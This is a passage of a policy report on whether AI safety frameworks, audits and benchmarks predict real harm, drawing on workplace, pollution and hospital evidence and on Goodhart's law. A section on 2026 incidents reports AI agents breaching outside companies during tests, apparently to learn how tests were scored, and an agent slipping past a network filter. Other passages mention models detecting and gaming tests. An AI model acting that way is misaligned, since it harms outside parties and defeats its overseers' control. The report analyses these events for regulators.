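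Validating an index is even more demanding. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning an index purely from experiments takes at least as many long-run experiments as the index has measures. Learning an index of ten process measures this way would take at least ten separate long-run experiments that test rules on developers.

Experiments on users are much easier than experiments on companies. A developer could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users, then check whether the safeguard's test score predicted the change in fraud or self-harm. This would help validate the test as a surrogate for those harms when it is used on that kind of safeguard. A regulator would learn much less from such an experiment about company-wide measures, such as whether a board committee meets every month.

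The second need is outcome data. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues studied AI models that predict medical outcomes from measurements such as heart recordings in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026). They found that a small number of real outcomes can correct the bias in the predictions, but that without any, researchers can't test whether the predictions are valid stand-ins for outcomes. A regulator could similarly follow up a random sample of fraud or self-harm cases. For catastrophes, it could use near misses as the outcome, but it would then need evidence that rules that reduce near misses also reduce catastrophes.

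The relationship between the measure and harm also has to stay stable as models change. If a regulator validated a measure on chatbots that only answer questions, then applied it to agents that can move money and run software for hours without supervision, the scores would not be comparable. The agents can do harm in ways the chatbots couldn't, so the same score may go with much more harm. If validation takes three years and a developer replaces its models every few months, the result will describe models several generations old.

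Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem, because the drug stays the same while they wait for better evidence. In the meantime, they sometimes approve it provisionally based on a surrogate.

### Test scores as surrogates

Test results look like better surrogates than documents or staff numbers, because they describe the model that could do the harm. Many come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with fixed scoring rules. But *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared many models' scores and found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A larger model with more training may therefore get a better safety score even if its developer did no extra work on safety.

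Capability plays the same role here as headcount in the documentation example. Suppose a developer's score on a safety benchmark rises from 70 to 85 when it releases a larger model, but models of that size typically score 86. The improvement is then little evidence of better safeguards. The larger model may also be more useful to criminals, so harm could rise along with the score.

Some of the correlation between test scores and capability may be legitimate. A more capable model may give fewer wrong drug doses, and a test that detects this is working properly. A regulator should therefore compare the score of a developer's model with those of equally capable models, and also ask whether the harm tends to rise or fall as models get more capable.

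Later work raises a more basic doubt about whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examines tests of AI agents, in which a model carries out a task instead of just answering a question. It cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. On one set of airline booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. In another study cited in the paper, agents' success rates changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which software played the user.

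Caban argues that the errors from each part of a test multiply. If a test keeps 70% of the valid signal when someone writes the tasks, 80% when software simulates the users and 75% when another model grades the results, it keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. He presents this as a rule of thumb, and many of his figures come from other people's studies. He claims that people trust these tests too much, not that the tests are worthless.

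Benchmark coverage is a bigger problem for the American laws. Caban cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions to the capabilities that matter under the EU AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned hallucination, the tendency to make things up, and another 31% concerned reliability. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, which are central to a loss of control. Developers may test for these capabilities privately, but a regulator couldn't have judged the risk of losing control from the public benchmarks in the analysis.

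Prentice's criterion also shows why a good score is weaker evidence than a bad one. If a tester gets a model to write working instructions for a weapon, the regulator knows that the model can do it, even if the test misses other dangers. A good score shows that a model is safe only if the test covers every important way the model could do harm, and if equal scores still mean equal harm after a rule gives developers a reason to train for the test.

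## Do good processes and clean audits go with less harm in practice?

AI regulators can't yet measure whether developers under a safety rule cause less harm than developers outside it, but researchers in workplace safety, pollution control and health care have made such comparisons for decades. Some studies test whether checking on firms reduces harm, which matters to a legislator deciding whether to require audits. Others test whether firms with better scores or certificates cause less harm, which matters to an official deciding how far to trust a clean audit report.

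### Inspections chosen at random

The strongest evidence comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that inspects workplaces and can fine employers. One of its programmes focused on the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, particularly those with two to four times the average injury rate, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the American philanthropy Arnold Ventures. OSHA assigned some of these inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. These figures imply that an average workplace in the study would have had about 27 serious injuries in that time without an inspection.

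Random allocation avoids the selection bias that distorts most comparisons of this kind. A manager's concern for safety can't affect whether his factory is chosen, so the visited and unvisited factories should have been about equally safe to begin with.

The 9% fall in injuries applies to very dangerous workplaces, and the same percentage fall would prevent far fewer injuries in an ordinary office. It is also the average effect of being inspected, so it doesn't show whether workplaces where the inspector found nothing wrong were safer than those that failed.

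Johnson and colleagues also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted a visit would help most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. So a regulator with few inspectors may not need to know exactly how inspections prevent injuries, as long as it can predict where people will get hurt.

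In an earlier study, *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that had a random inspection with 409 similar ones that didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The published 95% confidence limits (−0.177 to −0.021 for injuries and −0.513 to −0.083 for costs) appear to be on a logarithmic scale, which would make them falls of 2% to 16% in injuries and 8% to 40% in costs.

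The Department of Labor's review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* explains that although the inspections were random, the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw, so they had to choose similar firms for comparison themselves. They matched firms on industry and region and left out those with fewer than ten employees or a recent inspection. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip workplaces selected in the draw, so a few of those could have ended up in the comparison group. The Department therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which supports the comparison.

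The researchers counted injuries using claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays people hurt at work, so employers might have discouraged claims after a visit instead of preventing accidents. The figures give some reason to doubt this. A sprained wrist is easier to hide than an amputation, so hiding injuries would have raised the average cost of a claim. By these estimates, the number of claims fell by 9.4% and their total cost by 26%, which made the average claim about 18% cheaper. But the confidence intervals are wide, so the pattern could be partly chance.

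Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales or credit ratings, or put firms out of business. This matters for regulation in general, because a rule that closed factories could lower injury figures as much as one that made them safer.

### Laws that require a plan

Safety inspectors look at machines and working conditions, but the AI laws in California and New York mostly require documents. These laws are more like an older form of management-based regulation, the state laws that made American factories write plans to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals.

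Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in the 14 states that had pollution planning laws with changes elsewhere. Plants under these laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than plants in other states did. They were also more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place. The effect seemed to fade after about six years, perhaps because plants made the cheapest changes first.

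This is encouraging for AI regulation, since the states could apparently reduce pollution without telling any factory what to do. However, the states chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may have pressured polluters in other ways too. The factories also reported their own releases, and Bennear measured them in pounds, so a pound of a mildly toxic chemical counted as much as a pound of a deadly one.

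A pollution plan may also work for reasons that don't apply to AI. Toxic waste often consists of materials the factory paid for, so an engineer who writes a plan may find ways to save money. An AI developer that examines its own model carefully may instead find reasons to delay a profitable release. Factories could also check whether their plans were working because they had to estimate their toxic releases every year, whereas an AI developer has no annual total for the risk of a biological attack.

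### Certified safety systems

Firms can also volunteer for an outside audit. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and ISO 45001 has since replaced it. To get a certificate, a company had to satisfy the auditor that it had put certain procedures in place, but the standard did not set a maximum number of injuries.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces. They found that certified workplaces were safer, partly because safer workplaces were more likely to seek a certificate and partly because certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%. Cases serious enough for the worker to need a different job or restricted duties fell by 24%.

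An example with invented numbers shows why a regulator should separate these effects. Suppose a typical factory has 7 injuries a year for every 100 workers, while factories that seek a certificate have 5 before they get it. Certification lowers their rate by 20%, to 4. A buyer who compares certified with uncertified factories will see a difference of 3 injuries and can reasonably use the certificate to pick a safer supplier. But a difference of 2 existed before certification. If the government made the certificate compulsory, a typical factory could expect its rate to fall from 7 to 5.6, not to 4, and it might fall by less if managers resented the requirement.

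The 20% estimate comes from matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and comparing how their injury rates changed. This accounts for differences that stay the same over time, but not for changes that coincide with certification. If a company hires a new safety director who fixes the dangerous machines and also applies for a certificate, the estimated effect of certification will include the injuries her repairs prevented.

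*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 certified manufacturers on the US stock market and found that safety improved after certification, but so did sales growth, labour productivity and profitability. This makes it hard to tell whether certification caused the safety gains. Good safety procedures might improve a whole business, or companies might get certified when new management is already improving everything else. The gains were larger in firms with complex operations whose parts depended closely on one another, where a mistake in one place is more likely to cause trouble in another. Studies of the same standard in other countries have had mixed results, and some small ones found no clear fall in injuries.

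### Hospital scores and accreditation

The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. In *Relationship Between Medicare's Hospital Compare Performance Measures and Mortality Rates*, Werner and Bradlow (2006) tested whether, among 3,657 American hospitals, those with better process scores had fewer deaths after adjusting for how sick their patients were. The scores measured how often staff gave recommended care, such as aspirin for a heart attack.

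Among heart attack patients, hospitals scoring at the 75th percentile had a death rate 0.5 percentage points lower in hospital and 1.2 points lower within a year than hospitals scoring at the 25th. For heart failure, the difference within a year was only 0.2 points and could have been due to chance. Higher scores went with fewer deaths, but a patient who used them to choose a hospital would have gained little.

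Trials had shown that aspirin saves the lives of heart attack patients, but if nearly every hospital already gives it, the aspirin score can't explain much of the difference in their death rates. The scores also covered only a few steps of care. A hospital could give every patient the recommended drugs and still be slow to notice when a patient started to bleed. The study compared hospitals at one point in time, so even the small differences might reflect better nurses or more money instead of the recorded care.

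Accreditation is a broader check, for which most American hospitals hire a private organization to inspect them. The rest rely on a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies reviewed, using records of more than four million patients aged 65 or over. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that didn't meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. The death rate after common operations was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals had a somewhat lower readmission rate for medical conditions, 22.4% against 23.2%.

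Both groups of hospitals had inspections, so the study shows only that private accreditation adds little to what a state agency achieves. It could not show how many patients would die if nobody inspected hospitals.

### Why some checks work better than others

The table compares the checks by what the checker examines, how the check could prevent harm, and whether firms chose to take part. The results cover different outcomes and comparison groups, so they can't be ranked by size.

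| Check | What someone examines | How it could prevent harm | Who takes part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal workplace inspections (Johnson and colleagues) | The workplace itself | The employer fixes the hazards found | Dangerous workplaces, some chosen by lottery | 9% fewer serious injuries |
| Pollution planning laws (Bennear) | A written plan | The factory finds and makes its own changes | All plants that the state's law covers | Roughly 30% lower releases at first, then fading |
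| OHSAS 18001 certificates (Viswanathan and colleagues) | Procedures and whether staff use them | Managers find hazards more reliably | Volunteers, who were already safer | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Hospital process scores (Werner and Bradlow) | Records of treatment | Patients get drugs that work | Most acute care hospitals | 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points fewer deaths within a year, depending on the condition |
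| Hospital accreditation (Lam and colleagues) | Records, staff and premises | Hospitals correct poor practices | Volunteers, compared with hospitals that a state inspects | 0.4 points fewer deaths from medical conditions, not statistically significant |

A check seems to help most when it leads someone to remove a cause of harm. If an inspector finds a saw without a guard and the employer fits one, that saw will injure fewer people. This fits the surrogate theory in the previous section, because the guard is on the causal path to the injury. The hospital scores show that being on the path isn't enough by itself. Aspirin is on the path too, but it is one of many things that affect whether a patient lives.

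The studies don't consistently show that physical checks work better than checks on paper, though there are reasons to expect it. An inspector who looks at the saw doesn't have to believe a document about it, and a firm that wants to look safe would have to fit the guard. Yet the pollution laws relied on written plans and apparently had a large effect for several years, while accreditors visit hospitals in person and seem to add little. Part of the explanation may be that the pollution plans made factories look at the harm itself, in pounds of chemicals. A plan that makes a company measure its own harm may do more than an inspection of its procedures.

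The fairly good results for certificates depend on which firms get certified. A certificate is most informative when it is voluntary and careless firms don't seek one, but then the firms that most need to improve stay outside the scheme. Illinois will avoid this from 2028 by requiring an annual audit from every large AI developer. However, having an audit will then no longer show that a company is more careful than its rivals, so regulators will have to look at what the auditor found. Those findings also depend on the auditor's incentives. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed those incentives, with large effects.

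In all five checks, the harm was also frequent enough to count. OSHA inspects workplaces that have several serious injuries a year, so employers are regularly reminded what the rules are for, and researchers can detect a 9% change.

### No comparable study of AI developers

No published study appears to show whether AI developers with better safety frameworks, better compliance or cleaner audits cause less downstream harm. The audits that Illinois requires haven't started, and outsiders can't calculate a harm rate for any large developer.

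Even with perfect records, there would be too few developers to measure the relationship precisely. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Suppose a researcher scored all 12 frameworks, measured each company's harm rate, and found a correlation of exactly zero. The 95% confidence interval would still run from about −0.57 to 0.57, so a high score could be a fairly good predictor of either less harm or more. OSHA's researchers could measure the effect only roughly even with hundreds of workplaces.

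### A rating of the frameworks

Researchers can read the frameworks and compare them with good practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced at the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed attempt. It scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria and supports each score with quotations and reasons that outsiders can check. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and fall into four groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

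The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could have done much better by adopting practices already in use. The gap between combined best practice and the median company was largest for governance, where the scores were 75% and 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this might be because companies can borrow governance methods from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk are still under development.

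Under the criteria, a developer should state how much risk it will accept, including both how likely the harm is and how severe. It should also set two linked thresholds, one for a measure of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability, and one for a measure of how well the safeguards work. If the model passes the first threshold, the safeguards have to reach the second, and the developer should stop if they can't. Both measures are proxies. A framework could get full marks for having precise thresholds even if nobody had shown that meeting them prevents harm.

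Every company's framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to tell whether a risk was severe. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had thought of yet. For loss of control, they typically described research directions, although the criteria asked for safeguards.

The wording also often left companies with broad discretion. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Several measured a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so if one company relaxed its safeguards, others could do the same without breaking their commitments. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

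Few frameworks made anyone independent responsible for checking. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a role close to an executive in charge of risk, and the median score on that criterion was zero.

These findings can help a regulator decide whether a framework is clear enough to enforce, but they are much less useful for deciding which developer is safest. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what they have committed to in writing, that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. A company would score well for publishing an excellent plan even if it ignored the plan, and would score badly if it ran excellent tests without publicly committing to them.

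The rating's 65 criteria follow an earlier proposal whose lead author also worked on the rating, so the results partly reflect how far companies agree with SaferAI about good risk management. Nobody has tested whether the criteria or their weights predict harm from AI. The criteria come from industries with strong safety records, but aviation also had many crashes to learn from, and it isn't clear how much of its success came from practices that can be written down.

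### A claim of near-zero correlation

*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), a preprint reviewing research on AI governance, claims a "near-zero correlation between these paperwork outputs and objective safety outcomes". The paperwork includes documents describing a model and records of committee meetings. If the claim were true, it would be a strong argument against laws that depend on safety frameworks.

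The paper doesn't support its claim of a correlation between paperwork and harm. It gives no correlation coefficient, sample or confidence interval, and doesn't specify which outcomes were measured or how. It attributes the result to "forensic analysis" without describing the analysis. Calculating a correlation would require at least two numbers for each company or system, one for the paperwork and one for the harm, and the main text contains no such data.

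The review's account of how studies were selected is also inconsistent. Its text describes 4,286 records from the database searches, with 2,914 left after removing duplicates and 518 read in full, but its table of searches lists 589 records in total and 518 after removing duplicates. The review also gives two explanations for excluding 388 studies. In one place, the reasons include being purely theoretical or coming from vendors. In another, the same number of studies are classed as moderate or low quality.

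Elsewhere Amin and colleagues reasonably make the weaker claim that the literature lacks proof that governance processes reduce harm, and they call for field studies that compare incidents and harm between similar systems under different safeguards. A correlation near zero would mean that someone had looked for a relationship and failed to find one, but hardly anyone has looked. A regulator therefore shouldn't use this paper as evidence that documentation fails.

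### When developers' own agents broke into other companies

Several incidents in 2026 gave a rough test of whether frameworks identify the right risks. While two leading developers were testing or training their AI agents, the agents got into outside computer systems without permission. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those systems.

The largest incident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face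 disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company discovered on July 20, four days later, that its agents were probably responsible.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during security tests that staff had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The tests dated back to April.

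The frameworks and assessments had identified part of this risk. Stelling and colleagues found that cyberattacks are one of the standard categories in the frameworks. OpenAI had already treated a model as "High" risk for cybersecurity in February, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Both companies were testing their models because they knew the models might be good at hacking.

They were much less prepared for a model that would attack an outside party during the test. This was partly a loss of control, the area where the 2025 rating had found the least developed safeguards. At least in Anthropic's case, it was also partly an ordinary engineering mistake, because a correctly sealed test would have kept the same model away from real companies. A framework can cover the right danger and still fail to prevent it if nobody checks that the test environment is sealed.

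The incidents also show how a process measure can reward harmful conduct. The hacking tests caused the harm, yet a regulator might reasonably count such tests and treat a higher number as a sign of care. A developer that ran twice as many in a poorly isolated environment would have scored better while exposing more outsiders to attack. An auditor could have learned more by trying to get out of the test environment than by confirming that the tests had taken place.

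No injuries were reported from these breaches, so they would probably not count as critical safety incidents under California law. The FRONTIER Act's definition is broader and would probably have covered them.

OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks and deciding to revise its rules, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This suggests the company thought the existing rules had fallen short. In September, another of its agents got around a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The September incident seems much milder than the one in July, but it happened after the company had tightened its controls.

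These few cases can't show whether better frameworks reduce harm. Anthropic had the highest score in the 2025 rating and still had several breaches, but it also has some of the most capable models and tests them heavily. It had also rewritten its framework in February 2026, so the score applies to an older version. A company with a worse framework might have had more breaches but failed to notice or disclose them. To compare the companies, a regulator would need to know how many tests each one ran, how capable its models were, and how thoroughly it searched its records afterwards.

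It is also easier to see a gap in a framework after an accident than before one. The agents' behaviour now looks like something developers should obviously have planned for, but many failures that never happened would look just as obvious if they had. Bengio and colleagues point out that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Future assessments may therefore miss dangers that a well-written framework lists.

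The cases also leave out the frameworks' successes. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If one of those safeguards has since stopped an attack, there may be no incident report to show it.

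## What happens to a measure when developers are rewarded for it?

In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for quantities that had moved closely with it. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) reports that in most cases the relationship broke down once the banks adopted the target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that such regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon [them] for control purposes", an observation now known as Goodhart's law.

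A regulator puts similar pressure on AI developers when it offers lower fines or lighter oversight to those with good scores.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants, which often occur together.

The regressional variant comes from ordinary measurement error. Suppose a regulator exempts the developer with the best test score from further checks. This developer is probably safer than average, but its score probably overstates its safety, because picking the highest score also favours large errors. If true safety and test error both follow a bell curve and vary equally, a developer that scores 20 points above average can be expected to be only 10 points safer than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and describes this variant as seemingly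 the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount high values. However, the gap between score and safety remains unless the measure is perfect.

In the extremal variant, the reward pushes the measure outside the range where people observed the pattern. Among models that refuse 80% to 95% of dangerous requests, the ones that refuse more may well be safer. But a developer could reach 99.9% by making its model refuse any question about poisons, so a nurse treating an overdose would get no answer. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the link between the measure and safety can change suddenly.

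The causal variant arises when the regulator's own action breaks the link between a measure and safety. Suppose careful directors tend to set up a safety committee and also pay for thorough testing, so developers with committees have safer models. If the regulator makes committees compulsory, careless developers will set them up too, without testing any more than before. The regulator can then no longer use committees to tell which developers have safer models, although nobody has cheated. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to planning windmills with a model of wind speeds that ignores how the windmills slow the wind.

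The adversarial variant involves someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. If a regulator paid developers for each dangerous flaw they fixed before release, a developer could leave easily fixed flaws in its early versions and be paid to fix them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to claim it.

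### Rare but enormous errors

A measure that is nearly always right can still be dangerous to reward if it is occasionally very wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

They then ask whether the measure M and the goal G are still correlated among the highest-scoring fraction α of cases. The answer depends on how often very large errors occur, which is described by the tail of the error's distribution. If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that the correlation fades extremely slowly as the selection gets stricter. If the tail is heavy, most errors may be small but a few are enormous, and the cases with those errors fill the top of the ranking. When the error's tail follows a power law and is heavier than the goal's, higher scores among the top cases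 go with worse results.

The table applies their two rough rules for how selective a regulator can be before the measure stops helping. If ρ is the overall correlation between the measure and the goal, and ε = √(1/ρ² − 1), the limit is about e^(−1/(2ε²)) for bell-curve errors and about ε for heavy-tailed ones.

| Correlation between measure and goal | Limit with bell-curve errors | Limit with heavy-tailed errors |
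|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Top 12% | Top 49% |
| 0.99 | Top one in 50 billion | Top 14% |

Choosing the best of 12 developers means choosing the top 8%. If a measure's errors are heavy-tailed, this would be too selective even with a 0.99 correlation between the measure and safety, which is far higher than any AI safety measure is likely to achieve. Nobody seems to have measured how heavy the tails are for safety tests, but they could well be heavy, because a developer that trains its model on the test questions might get a nearly perfect score for a dangerous model.

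These limits assume that the error is unrelated to the goal, which is doubtful if careless developers are the most likely to cheat. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that with bell-curve errors, pushing up the measure still raises the goal, provided the goal varies more than the error does. They also construct an example in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest when the goal is low. In that example, the goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises.

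In that example the goal falls faster when the tail is somewhat lighter, because an error of a given size then requires an even lower value of the goal. So heavier tails aren't always worse. A regulator also needs to know which developers make the large errors.

### Paying for one task out of two

Even a measure with no error can be bad to reward if it covers only part of a developer's work. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom found that when workers divide their effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others, a strong reward for the measurable tasks can draw effort away from the rest. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, used a multitask model to describe performance measures by their distortion, which is roughly how far they reward the wrong mix of tasks, and their risk, which is how much they depend on luck.

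A simple version with distortion but no luck shows how strong a reward should be. Suppose a developer can put effort into testing a model before release, a₁, and into watching for misuse afterwards, a₂. Write the two together as a = (a₁, a₂). The model has four parts:

- The effort costs the developer |a|²/2, or half of a₁² + a₂², so each extra unit costs more than the last.
- The effort prevents harm worth f·a, meaning f₁a₁ + f₂a₂.
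- The regulator can't see this harm reduction, but it sees a measure equal to g·a.
- The regulator pays a reward of b for each unit of the measure. The reward could also be a fine that the developer avoids.

The developer chooses its effort to maximize the reward minus the cost, b(g·a) − |a|²/2. Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = bg

The developer therefore divides its effort according to g, the measure, and ignores f. The reward only moves money from one party to another, so the net benefit to society is the harm prevented minus the cost of the effort, f·a − |a|²/2. Substituting a = bg gives

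b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

This is largest when

b = f·g/|g|²

and the benefit is then (f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the regulator could reward harm reduction directly, the developer would choose a = f and the benefit would be |f|²/2. Dividing the first benefit by the second gives the share that the measure can achieve:

(f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g. The angle is zero if the measure values the two activities in the same proportions as harm reduction does, and it grows as the proportions diverge.

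Suppose, with invented numbers, that f = (3, 4) and g = (5, 0), so watching for misuse prevents more harm per unit of effort than testing does, but the regulator measures only testing. Then f·g = 15 and |g|² = 25, and the best reward is b = 0.6. The developer chooses a = (3, 0), which prevents 9 units of harm at a cost of 4.5, for a net benefit of 4.5. The ideal effort, (3, 4), would prevent 25 units at a cost of 12.5, for a net benefit of 12.5. Rewarding the measure therefore achieves 36% of the possible net benefit.

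The next table shows what happens at other levels of reward.

| Reward per unit, b | Effort on testing | Measure | Harm prevented | Cost of effort | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 30 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Each increase in the reward beyond 0.6 makes the developer spend more on extra tests than they are worth, and at 1.2 the rule has no net benefit. A regulator that looked only at the measure would still think the rule was working better as the reward rose.

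The reward should be weaker the further the measure diverges from harm. For given lengths of f and g, the best reward is proportional to cos θ, so it falls to zero when θ reaches 90 degrees. Improving the measure helps much more than fine-tuning the reward. If the regulator could also count some of the work on misuse, so that g = (4, 3), the best reward would rise to 0.96 and the share of the benefit to 92%.

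In practice a regulator doesn't know f, because that would require knowing how much harm each activity prevents. It can still identify useful activities that a measure leaves out, and be cautious with large penalties if there are many. This is one argument for the modest fines in the state AI laws, at least for breaches that have little to do with safety.

The example is also optimistic in that more testing does not reduce monitoring for misuse. If the same engineers do both jobs, as in Holmström and Milgrom's analysis, a stronger reward for testing could increase total harm, as the documentation rule did in the earlier example with a fixed number of staff.

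Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI developers. The benchmarks in the simulation gave reasoning and coding more weight than users' needs warranted, and at times gave safety less. The developers learned from their results which investments raised scores fastest, and their scores on some benchmarks then overstated the benefit to users. Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses because its assumptions partly produce this gap.

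### Volkswagen's test software

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) learned that Volkswagen was cheating on emissions tests. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the company's engineers had written software that detected a test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. About 11 million diesel cars worldwide had the software, and the EPA said some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

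Volkswagen's customers wanted powerful, economical cars, which would have been harder to build with emissions controls running fully all the time. The company's software ran the controls fully only during tests, so the cars could pass without losing much power or economy. An AI developer could similarly build a system that applies its strictest safeguards only when it detects an evaluator's account. AI models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, even if no one designed them to.

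### Hospital targets in England

English hospitals gamed their targets through ordinary management decisions. From 2001 to 2005, the government published an annual rating of zero to three stars for each National Health Service trust, the type of organization that runs hospitals. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, describe this as "naming and shaming". In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), they write that the government combined targets with "an element of terror" and assumed that problems of measurement and gaming didn't matter.

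One target concerned waiting times in emergency departments. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were seen that quickly. Thomas and Uminsky, who report these figures from Bevan and Hood, write that some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency department to meet the target. Some kept patients waiting outside in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Gaming may not explain the whole gap of 21 percentage points, because patients can misremember how long they waited or count from a different moment.

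Bevan and Hood identified three forms of gaming that were already familiar from Soviet factories, and an AI regulator could meet all of them:

- **Ratchet effects:** a factory director who beats the plan by too much gets a harder plan next year. A developer that expects the same might hold back a cheap safety improvement until the regulator asks for it.
- **Threshold effects:** performance gathers around the target. If a model has to refuse 95% of dangerous test questions, a developer whose model refuses 99% gains nothing from the difference and may relax its safeguards to please users.
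- **Output distortions:** managers meet the target by neglecting something important that nobody measures, such as the patients whose operations the hospital cancelled.

### Staying below a threshold

A developer can also escape a rule by making its model appear too small for the rule to cover. The laws in California and the European Union use the number of calculations used to train a model as a proxy for how dangerous it might be.

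Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, describe several ways to lower the count. A developer might leave out the computing used to prepare data or to train versions it later discarded. It might also train a powerful "teacher" model, use the teacher's answers to train a second model, and count only the second. In a hypothetical case, the teacher takes 8 × 10²⁵ calculations and the second model takes 4 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is above California's threshold of 10²⁶, but the second model alone is well below it.

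Costs are just as easy to understate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. According to Casper and colleagues, this figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that served as V3's teacher. DeepSeek hadn't reported what R1 cost, so outsiders couldn't correct the figure. Casper and colleagues use the case to show that narrow accounting can mislead, and don't claim that DeepSeek was trying to avoid a law.

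Some loopholes are hard to close without creating others. If regulators count safety tests toward a computing threshold, a developer just below it has a reason to test less. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, but developers could then relabel ordinary training as safety work, much as health insurers exaggerate diagnoses to collect higher payments. Casper and colleagues would therefore make developers justify each exemption in a report that others can audit.

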